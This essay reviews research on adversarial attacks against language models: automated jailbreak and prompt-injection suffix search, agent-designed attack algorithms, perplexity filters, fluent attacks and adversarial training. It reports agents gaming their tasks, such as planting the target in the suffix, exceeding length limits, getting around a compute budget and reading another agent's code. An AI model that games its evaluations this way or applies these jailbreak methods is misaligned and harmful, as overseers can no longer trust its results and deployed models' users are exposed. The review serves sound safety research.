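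This result supports the claim that discreteness protects language models, but only in one narrow case. An attacker without gradients who wants exact, meaningless output can't get it with this much computation, at least with these methods. This test has no equivalent of the template, the selection of final suffixes or the loose definition of success that made gradient-free jailbreaks work.

Rankings from jailbreak studies don't carry over among gradient methods either. Faster-GCG outperformed GCG on harmful requests with an eighth of the evaluations. Here its five losses average about 10.8, more than twice GCG's, although it did reasonably well on Gemma 2 2B. Its standard settings may not suit the other models.

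### Tuning or invention

An agent that runs 100 experiments could just be finding better settings for existing methods. The researchers checked this with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. They gave Optuna 100 trials on Qwen2.5 for each of the 25 best earlier methods. Its lowest loss on the training targets was 1.41. The agent got below that on its sixth attempt and eventually reached 0.12.

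The agent's advantage is smaller on new targets. The best average loss over the five models was 3.23 before tuning, 2.51 after tuning and 1.85 with the agent's designs, so ordinary tuning accounts for about half of the improvement. The comparison also favors the agent somewhat, because it worked on three models and Optuna on one. Tuning on one model can make an attack worse on another. Optuna's settings for ADC lowered its loss on Qwen2.5 from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89.

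On the way to version 82, the agent first combined several published variants of GCG in one program, which it abandoned after getting a loss of 5.2 on the training targets. It then took ADC, the relaxation that gradually forces each mixture down to one token, and added the gradient scaling that Li, Guo and colleagues had devised for GCG. After seven rounds of adjusting the settings, the loss was 0.54. ADC optimizes several suffixes at once and averages their losses, so each suffix gets a smaller gradient when there are more of them. The agent summed the losses instead, which removed that dependence and made the other settings easier to tune. With this change and another 46 rounds of adjustment, the loss fell to 0.12.

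Many of the agent's attempts failed. Applying the same gradient scaling to PGD gave a loss of 8.7. A version of ADC that computed gradients at rounded tokens, somewhat as PEZ does, had a loss of 11.9, and one that replaced ADC's rule for narrowing the mixtures had a loss of 12.1.

The belief that relaxation fails on text came largely from GBDA and PEZ, which fail again under equal computation, with average losses of 11.0 and 11.2. But PGD and ADC tie with GCG, and the best designs in the comparison derive from ADC. The decisive addition to ADC changed how the gradient flows back through the model and left the rounding step alone. Because the reported losses are for real tokens, this suggests that ADC had been held back on Qwen2.5 by a gradient that led it to the wrong mixtures, rather than by the rounding gap.

 

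Relaxation is not clearly the best approach, however, since swap searches did better on Llama 2. In a separate experiment, agent-designed methods bypassed an open safety classifier from OpenAI more often than any earlier method did, and the best of these designs were swap searches. *Claudini* gave lower success rates for both the old and new methods in its conference abstract than in its latest version.

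### From random tokens to a hardened model

Forcing random tokens is an artificial task, so the researchers also tried the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to ignore instructions in material marked as untrusted. Each test paired a harmless user request with an untrusted document, to which the attacker added an instruction and a 20-token suffix. The attack succeeded if the model produced one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked.

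The best designs by Claude Opus 4.6 and by a second agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50 requests, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model, the two agents' designs reached 84 and 92 percent. Neither agent had worked on this model, on prompt injection or on any model with such training, so their attack algorithms generalized beyond the problems they were developed on.

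A single word is a much easier target than ten random tokens, which is partly why an algorithm that leaves a high loss on some models can still succeed every time here. Discreteness also limits the result, because the researchers fed the model token numbers without turning them into text first. Suppose a suffix contains the tokens "um" and "brella" in a row, and the vocabulary also includes "umbrella". If an attacker types the suffix into a document, the tokenizer may produce the single token, and the model then receives a different input from the one the algorithm optimized. The researchers acknowledge that some of their suffixes may change in this way. The 100 percent success rate therefore applies to token sequences, and an attacker who can submit only text might do worse.

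Many of the successful suffixes contained recognizable fragments of instructions mixed with code and foreign words. Although the search optimized only for a lower loss, it found some of the same methods a human attacker would use.

### What the agents needed, and where they cheated

The researchers repeated the random-token task with four agents. The losses below are for Qwen2.5.

| Agent or method | Training targets | New targets |
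|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best earlier method before tuning | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |

Claude and Kimi independently arrived at the same algorithm, ADC with scaled gradients, and their versions differed only in a few settings. GLM-5.1 did worse than automatic tuning, so using an agent does not guarantee progress.

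All four had the library of earlier methods. When the researchers gave Claude and GPT-5.5 only GCG, Claude's best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. Both agents still had internet access. Claude used it to find the Probe-Sampling method and download the small draft model that the method needs, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Without the library, even the better agent did worse than Optuna had done with it, so most of what the agents achieved depended on work that people had already published, coded and measured.

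GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut within eight attempts. A 15-token suffix has room for the ten target tokens, so the agent started the search with the target already in the suffix. This brought the loss on new targets down to 0.04, lower than any genuine optimizer achieved. The researchers wanted better algorithms, so they excluded the result and told the agent not to do this again.

The excluded result is valuable evidence about discreteness because it proves that suffixes with a loss of 0.04 exist on Qwen2.5, much as the brute-force tests by Carlini and colleagues proved that solutions existed on GPT-2. GCG failed to find these suffixes and reached a loss of only 7.62. The result also shows that knowing models tend to repeat what they have just read helped more than 290,000 evaluations did. But exploiting this tendency worked less well on Meta-SecAlign-70B than the tuned earlier methods, presumably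 because that model's training discourages it from repeating untrusted text.

Claude cheated more openly in the experiment on the safety classifier. After about 95 of its 189 versions, it had run out of real improvements. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and got around the compute budget by starting each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the attack did no better on new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read the agent's programs and tried to build on them. The researchers then stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

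People still chose when to change models, ruled out shortcuts and kept some targets hidden from the agents. Without those hidden targets, the agents' cheating would have looked like the best result of the run.

### Programs that direct other language models

The agent in *Claudini* writes programs that search numerically over tokens. In *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 instead writes programs that prompt other language models to compose and revise jailbreak messages. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several programs, tests them on a few harmful requests, and adds the most successful to an archive that it reads before writing the next ones. *AgenticRed* thus evolves the kind of procedure that people designed by hand for PAIR.

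The resulting programs succeeded on 96 percent of requests to Llama 2, 98 percent to Llama 3 8B and 100 percent to Qwen3-8B. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 60, 88 and 83 percent, respectively. Without further adjustment, the programs succeeded on every request to GPT-5.1, 88 percent to GPT-5.2 and 48 percent to Claude Haiku 4.5. They succeeded on 60 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where two human-designed methods did better.

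The judge inflated these rates slightly. When five people checked 200 replies, they found that the judge had counted a quarter of the failures as successes. A stricter evaluator, which grades replies from 0 to 1, gave the attacks on Llama 2 an average of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

AgenticRed depended on its starting material just as *Claudini* did. Its archive began with two human-written programs. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one, the search stopped improving after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the search never matched the original result. They also found that the programs resembled one another. Over ten generations on Llama 2, every program used attack templates, crossover and mutation, all familiar from published work.

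*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested how much an agent gains from being free to rewrite its attack program. Claude Code spent 30 rounds working on the same jailbreak program for GPT-4.1 under each of three sets of rules. Its average success rate in the later rounds was 46 percent when it could change only numerical settings, 64 percent when it could also add written strategies, and 79 percent when it could rewrite anything. The best single rounds reached 55, 83 and 85 percent respectively, so compared with adding strategies, full freedom mainly made good results more consistent. The unrestricted agent's eight new techniques each combined two or more of the nine it had started with.

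This fits the comparison with Optuna. Tuning hyperparameters stops producing improvements early, and the remaining gains come from combining known components in new ways.

### When nobody prepares the problem

These agents worked under favorable conditions, because someone had already built the program that ran each attack, chosen the score and collected the methods. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had much less prepared for them. The benchmark contains 75 defenses for image classifiers, of which 51 use the code researchers published and 24 were rewritten as exercises for students. The agent gets the code and must write an attack that cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

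Discreteness is barely an obstacle for images, so the benchmark shows what else can stop an automated attacker. The agent had to get the defended model running, make it differentiable, take one gradient step and then take many. Of the 51 published defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack worked on 11, or 21 percent. Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, most often because the defense altered the image with complicated Python code that was hard to convert into a usable form. Almost all of the nine defenses that the agent ran but couldn't make differentiable contained a step with no straightforward differentiable version. Sixteen defenses were written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, and none of the models broke any of them because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist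 in that version. The agent never found the right remedy for defenses that hid their gradients.

The results improved within months. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that several agents together broke 37 percent of the published defenses and 87 percent of the exercises, and that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 and 79 percent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The gap between published defenses and exercises is more likely to last. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly observes that automated research in general works best when people have already settled how to represent the problem and measure success.

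AI agents are good at problems where solutions are hard to find but easy to score. Text attacks on models with open weights are this kind of problem. The loss is a single number, any suffix is allowed, and a run takes minutes. Even if discreteness makes the search hard, the attacker still has a clear score for an agent to improve.

### A lower bound

*Claudini* found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' designs. The few original ideas were ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing some tokens at random after a long period without progress. The paper still calls the result a lower bound on what research agents can do, because the smallest unit of work in its loop is one complete attack, while a human researcher would stop halfway, look at what was going wrong and test part of an idea. It suggests that a better loop might produce real novelty.

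The lower bound is trivial in one sense, since any demonstration sets one. We can only guess how much higher the agents could go. Claude and Kimi settled on the same algorithm, and AgenticRed kept returning to the same techniques, which could mean that agents trained on the same literature tend to produce the same ideas. A more flexible loop might not fix that, and nobody in these studies tried one.

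The results give a firmer lower bound on how vulnerable the models are, because each loss in the table comes from an actual suffix and the lowest possible loss can be no higher. The agents reduced the loss from 3.23 to 1.85 using little besides components of published attacks, so researchers who had tested models with those components one at a time had overestimated the models' resistance. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the improvement was original, but originality would matter on a model like Llama 2, where recombining known methods brought no gain.

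In *Heads of Security*, an overlapping team (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later used the loop against a new defense, which uses small learned gates to reduce how much a model attends to untrusted text. For a gate with value $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, the model adds $\ln \sigma$ to each untrusted token's attention score, which multiplies that token's weight by $\sigma$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Each attention head has its own gates, so some parts of the model can still use a document's content while others stop following instructions in it.

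A newer agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, started from *Claudini*'s best attack and spent 50 rounds improving it against the gated model. Its final attack combined a relaxation with a subsequent discrete search over real tokens, an approach that Hu and colleagues had found effective in 2024. On two sets of 100 tests, the attack needed 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation to succeed on half the tests with the gates as without them.

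The gates were far more effective against an attacker that writes readable text. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. On one set of tests, the best such attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time against the unprotected model but only 10 percent against the gated one. The agent's token search passed 50 percent on the same set within its budget. The search had the advantage of the model's gradients and a 120-token suffix, but it still often succeeded against a defense that had stopped most attacks in readable text.

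## What the cost of searching text gives attackers and defenders

The fourth premise is that the remaining search takes more computation than real attackers have. In 2023, Jain and colleagues estimated that attacks on text required 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They proposed limiting how many times an attacker in an experiment may run the model, much as vision researchers limit how far an attacker may change each pixel.

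One GCG attack used 513,000 evaluations spread over two models, while one to five gradient computations can be enough to fool an image classifier. But these attacks differ in their goals as well as their inputs, and changing a classifier's label is easier than making a language model write something it was trained to refuse. Carlini and colleagues attacked language models through images using up to 500 gradient steps, which take roughly as much computation as 1,500 evaluations. GCG's 256,000 evaluations per request are about 170 times as many.

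Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) give a similar figure in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A GCG-based method needs 2,570 forward or backward passes through the model to produce one adversarial training example, 128.5 times as many as the 20 needed by a method that adjusts embeddings. Neither comparison holds the strength of the attack fixed, but they suggest that only about two of the five or six orders of magnitude come from searching over tokens, and the rest from the harder goal.

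### Filtering out gibberish

Jain and colleagues also tested a cheap defense. GCG suffixes are usually gibberish, which a language model can detect by measuring a text's perplexity:

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 33 means the model was as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it had to choose among 33 equally likely ones. The filter blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain harmful request in the collection. On five models, it let through at most 1 percent of the prompts with GCG suffixes. A version that checked ten tokens at a time let through none.

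An attacker who knows about the filter can include fluency in the objective:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

Jain and colleagues would have expected an optimizer to satisfy both terms quickly on images. On text, raising $\alpha$ soon pushed GCG's success rate below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the largest weight at which the attack still had an effect, almost all prompts passed the plain filter but only about 20 percent passed the ten-token version. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32 to 52 percent, and more of the prompts passed the ten-token filter. A longer suffix allows more solutions, but a search with a fixed budget covers a smaller share of the possible suffixes.

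The filter also flagged about 6 percent of normal instructions in its plain form and 9 percent in its ten-token form. Jain and colleagues considered these too many to reject outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks.

They tried two other defenses that disturb the suffix. In the first, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target model read it. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 5 percent, the same rate as with no suffix. It also made the model's answers to ordinary instructions about 10 percent worse. The other defense randomly split tokens into smaller pieces, so the model received the same text as different tokens. This cut the success rate on Vicuna to 52 percent, which shows that many suffixes depended on their exact tokens.

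Jain and colleagues found that an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can get around paraphrasing. The attacker first finds a suffix that works on the target, then uses GCG on the paraphraser to make it output that suffix. In their demonstration, Llama 2 reproduced all ten tokens of the suffix. They were less sure about the perplexity filter, and wrote that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

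### Fluent attacks

That changed within a year, when Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, optimized prompts with an average perplexity below 33 that succeeded on more than 93 percent of harmful requests to Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna.

Their optimizer could insert and delete tokens as well as swap them, and it chose candidates from tokens that the model itself considered likely, as BEAST does. It also used longer texts than GCG. At first, the fluency term alone produced text that the target model rated as probable but people would find nonsensical, often because it repeated the same token. Thompson and Sklar therefore averaged the perplexity over several models and added a penalty for repetition:

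$$L_{\text{rep}} = \frac{C}{M} \sum_{v} (n_v - 1)^{1.5}$$

Here $M$ is the length of the prompt, $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in it, and $C$ sets the strength of the penalty. A token that occurs twice adds 1 to the sum, and one that occurs five times adds 8.

Thompson and Sklar also changed the attack's objective. With the usual token-forcing loss, the search kept finding prompts that contained part of the target text, which the model then repeated. Llama 2 often wrote the desired opening but then went back to refusing. Thompson and Sklar therefore forced only the first few tokens. For the rest of the reply, they optimized the prompt to make the attacked model imitate a copy of itself that they had retrained on 2,500 harmful replies.

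Anyone with the retrained copy could use it directly, so the attack matters more if the prompts also work on other models. Thompson and Sklar optimized one prompt that succeeded on 88 to 90 percent of new requests to Llama 2, Phi-3 and Vicuna, and they report that it also worked on closed models. Its average perplexity was higher, at 118.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared five attacks under one filter and counted the operations each attack used. Their filter doesn't use a neural network. It estimates how likely each token is after the previous one by counting pairs in a trillion tokens of text:

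$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{\text{count}(w_{n-1})}$$

They add 1 to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't have zero probability. The filter takes eight tokens at a time, computes their perplexity from the geometric mean of the seven pair probabilities, and rejects them if it is above 38,276, a limit that 99.9 percent of normal text passes. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and an unseen pair one in a billion. Six ordinary pairs and one unseen pair give a perplexity of about 7,200, which passes. Replacing another ordinary pair with an unseen one raises the perplexity to about 52,000, and the filter rejects the tokens.

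The filter stopped almost all unmodified attacks by GCG and by the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks, mostly by discarding candidates that the filter would reject. This worked much better than the 2023 approach of adding a fluency term to GCG's loss. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Ten models, no filter | Ten models, adapted to filter | Llama 2 7B, no filter | Llama 2 7B, adapted to filter |
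|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the low success rates in the 2023 tests gave a false sense of security, and that discrete optimization beats attacks by language models even when the text has to be fluent. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second rests mainly on results from random search, which benefited from a human-written template. Without a template, GCG was only 5 points ahead of AutoDAN on average. The attacks also had different stopping rules, so some used much less computation than others.

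A stricter filter helps more. When the limit let through only 95 percent of normal text, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25 percent success rate against Llama 2. But a filter this strict would be a serious burden on users, especially outside English. Even the lenient filter rejected 69 percent of requests translated into Finnish and 60 percent into Hungarian, because its counts came from mostly English text.

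### Minutes, not millennia

The agents that designed attack algorithms could use up to $10^{17}$ operations for each suffix. A single accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, would take 250 seconds if it sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which would cost about 21 cents at a rental price of $3 an hour. Real programs use the hardware less efficiently, and published GCG attacks on Llama 2 took roughly 20 to 46 minutes per request.

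Filters increase the time an attack takes. At the same speed, the median random searches that Boreiko and colleagues report for 50 requests to Llama 2 would take the following times.

| Filter | Operations | Time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 1.4 minutes | 90% |
| Pair counts | $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 2.2 minutes | 62% |
| Llama 2's own perplexity, in windows | $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 9.8 minutes | 62% |

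The attack needed 4.5 times as much computation against the neural filter as against the pair counts, but the neural filter didn't stop any more attacks. Boreiko and colleagues argue that researchers with a fixed compute budget could mistake the extra computation for robustness.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of searching text from the difficulty of breaking encryption. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but not if a cluster of ordinary accelerators can break it in a day. A 128-bit encryption key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. If testing each value took one operation, a million accelerators, each performing about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, would need about 27 billion years to test them all.

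The designer of a cipher can also double the work of guessing the key by adding one bit, with almost no extra work for legitimate users. A chatbot's designer has no comparable option. Allowing longer messages increases the number of possible texts, but it also increases the number that work for the attacker. Jain and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation for attacking a given defense. Such a proof would turn the difficulty of search into a guarantee, but none of the defenses tested here has one.

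### What worst-case theorems establish

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt produces a given output is NP-complete. The same kind of theorem holds for continuous inputs, where attacks are easy, so the result does not guarantee that discreteness protects language models.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given limits on its inputs and outputs. Like Yu and colleagues, they start from 3-SAT, a puzzle in which every clause lists three conditions and at least one of them must be true. With inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, a small piece of network computes

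$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

for each clause. This is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with $n$ clauses has a solution exactly when some input makes these outputs add up to $n$.

The proof then has to cover inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1. It is enough to add a unit that computes

$$x - \max(0,\; 2x - 1)$$

and to require a result of 0. This expression equals the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$, so only 0 and 1 remain. (The component printed in *Reluplex* for this purpose also admits 0.5, but the theorem holds with this one.) The inputs are now continuous, and the problem is as hard as before.

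This theorem, like Yu and colleagues' result, is about the worst case, and a few gradient steps still fool most ordinary image classifiers. Cryptography depends on problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and neither theorem establishes that kind of hardness for trained models.

Finding an adversarial input can also be much easier than proving that none exists. Katz and colleagues tested small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 units of the kind in their proof. At one test point, their program found adversarial inputs in 24 to 239 seconds. At another, the program took four hours to prove that none existed within the largest distance they tried. This kind of hardness mainly burdens the defender, who wants to prove that no adversarial input exists.

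### What the defender pays

Expensive attacks also make defenses expensive to build. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to resist:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner part of adversarial training looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage to example $x$, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that damage. On images, the inner search takes a few gradient steps. Jain and colleagues thought the search would take too much computation on text, so they trained on attack prompts written by people instead. GCG's success rate on the trained models was 95 to 96 percent, almost the same as before training.

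R2D2, published in 2024, did use GCG during training. One update of the weights took 26 minutes on a single accelerator. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffixes with small changes to the embeddings of the request, found with ten gradient steps, which cut an update to 3.2 seconds (with a quarter as many examples). The whole training took at least 299 times less computation. For each changed request, they lowered the loss

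$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)$$

where $y$ is a refusal and $\hat{y}$ a harmful reply. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. They also trained on ordinary conversations, or kept the model close to its original version, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The changed embeddings are not real tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to between 5 and 10 percent of the average size of an embedding, which is usually too little to reach another token. Training on the changed embeddings still made models more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and one version of Phi-3 withstood every attack in the main tests. The same training without the changes did not make models more robust.

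Discreteness therefore favors the defender. The developer has the weights and can train against continuous attacks, which take little computation, while an outside attacker has to submit text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for why robustness to continuous attacks carries over to text attacks. The developer may also be able to train against discrete attacks with less computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence from Fu and colleagues that training against suffixes of one length protects against longer suffixes, whose length grows with the square of the training length.

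Later tests found a large gap in this protection. *MixAT* (2025) counted a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeded. After continuous training, GCG succeeded on 7.5 percent of requests to Llama 3 8B, but at least one attack succeeded on 82.5 percent. Most of the successes came from attacks that reword the request. The *MixAT* method therefore applies the continuous changes to persuasive rewordings as well as to the plain request. With this method, 15 percent of requests to the Zephyr model were broken, compared with 70 percent after continuous training alone.

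Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, then tried an attack that neither method had used in training. The attack, called inpainting, gives a diffusion language model a harmful reply and has the model fill in a prompt that could have come before it. The resulting prompts are varied and fairly natural. The table shows success rates on Llama 3 8B, with a version of *MixAT* that also trains on GCG suffixes.

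| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Continuous on inpainted prompts | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Hu and colleagues explain the gap by separating two sources of error. Continuous training finds the worst change near each request in the training data, but the data cover only a small part of the ways people can phrase a request. Translating a request or putting it in the past tense can take it outside that part. Their own method, in the last row, adds inpainted prompts to the data. Part of its advantage comes from training on the kind of attack that beat the other methods, and its 36 percent failure rate is still high.

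The attacks that still work are therefore mostly natural texts, which an attacker can find without searching through gibberish. The extra robustness also made the models less useful. Llama 3's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.66 to 0.46 with either continuous training or the method of Hu and colleagues.

### Testing on a budget

A developer without enough compute to run strong attacks also can't find out how robust a model is. Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 requests because GCG required so much compute. If all 40 attacks fail, the true success rate of those same attacks could still be as high as about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An untested attack could succeed much more often.

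The wording of the tests can mislead as well. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when they phrased it politely. Polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. The model had partly learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were all commands. Common benchmarks did not reveal this because they measured usefulness without the formatting that puts the model in chat mode.

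Rando and colleagues argue that such problems make progress harder to measure on language models than on image classifiers. With images, a researcher can limit the size of the change, run a strong automatic attack and count the wrong labels. For some defenses, researchers can even prove that no change within the limit will work. With chatbots, "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker can use any text. A defense whose output filter is similar to the judge that scores the attack can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies as the judge. Companies also change their models without notice, so another researcher may not be able to repeat the test.

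Only part of this comes from discreteness. Even with a perfect text optimizer, someone would still have to define harm. But a failed attack would then be good evidence that the model had resisted, whereas now it is often unclear whether the search was just too weak. Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow problems with exact definitions, as vision researchers did, although a decade of work hasn't fully solved those problems.

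### Attacks that move between models

Companies that keep a model's weights secret deny attackers its gradients. This would also hinder an attack on continuous inputs, so it is a separate protection from discreteness. An attacker can try to get around it by optimizing an input on an open model and hoping it also works on the closed one.

Text suffixes optimized on one model sometimes work on others. Nurlanov and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models, and these worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on fewer than a quarter of those to GPT-4 Turbo. Readable prompts seem to transfer better. Hu and colleagues tested prompts created for Llama 3 8B on five other models, two of them trained to resist attacks. Inpainted prompts transferred much more often than GCG suffixes or best-of-N variations.

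Adversarial images usually transfer between models less well than adversarial text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model within about 500 gradient steps, but it had little or no effect on others, even those that shared the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

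An image optimized on one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of that model. When two systems started from identical components and differed only in some additional training data, the image raised the score for harmful and useful replies from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it was optimized on. Further training of the same system weakened the effect. An image optimized on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack, but an outsider rarely has that many close relatives of a commercial model.

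Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks transfer if they work through data that all models of a kind receive, such as text, but not if they work through internal vectors, which mean different things in different models. They built attacks of the second kind on image classifiers and language models, and these broke their targets but didn't transfer. Their image attacks of the first kind did transfer between vision-language models, so the difference in transfer doesn't come from images as such.

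Restricting attacks to text can also help an attacker who lacks access to the target model's weights. An optimized embedding is easy to find, but it is tied to one model's internal vectors. A suffix made of real tokens takes more searching, but once found, it can be used as input to other models.

### Resistance in deployed models

Deployed chatbots differ greatly in how well they resist attacks, although nearly all of them read tokens. Hagendorff and colleagues used reasoning models as attackers, and these did far better against DeepSeek-V3 than against Claude 4 Sonnet. The same adapted random search succeeded on 96 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 45 percent of requests to Gemma 7B. All four models read discrete tokens, so discreteness can't explain why some resist attacks better than others.

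Training can make a model harder to attack without changing its vocabulary. In tests by Hu and colleagues, continuous training cut GCG's success rate against Llama 3 from 39 to 4 percent. Commercial systems also add classifiers that block messages, and many hide the token probabilities that a search could use. These measures can add to the protection from discreteness. A search over tokens needs many trials, so hiding the score or suspending suspicious accounts hinders it more than it would hinder an attacker who could follow a gradient. But the UK AI Security Institute's search beat deployed safeguards with only one bit of feedback per query.

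The protection from discreteness could be measured directly by attacking the same model through its embeddings and through text, then comparing the success rates. Only the developer can do this on a closed model, but attacks on open models give some idea of the answer. In early 2024, attacks on the embeddings of Llama 2 succeeded on every request, while GCG's success rate on the same model ranged from 2 to 64 percent depending on the test. Discreteness therefore seemed to provide a lot of protection. Better text optimizers have since exceeded 90 percent on the unchanged model, eliminating most of that apparent protection.

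Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they attribute this to progress against average attacks and see barely any progress against the worst ones. They also warn that layers of secret safeguards can protect users while preventing outsiders from learning how well the safeguards work. A low attack success rate on a closed system may therefore reflect good training, a good filter or a weak search, and outsiders often can't tell which.
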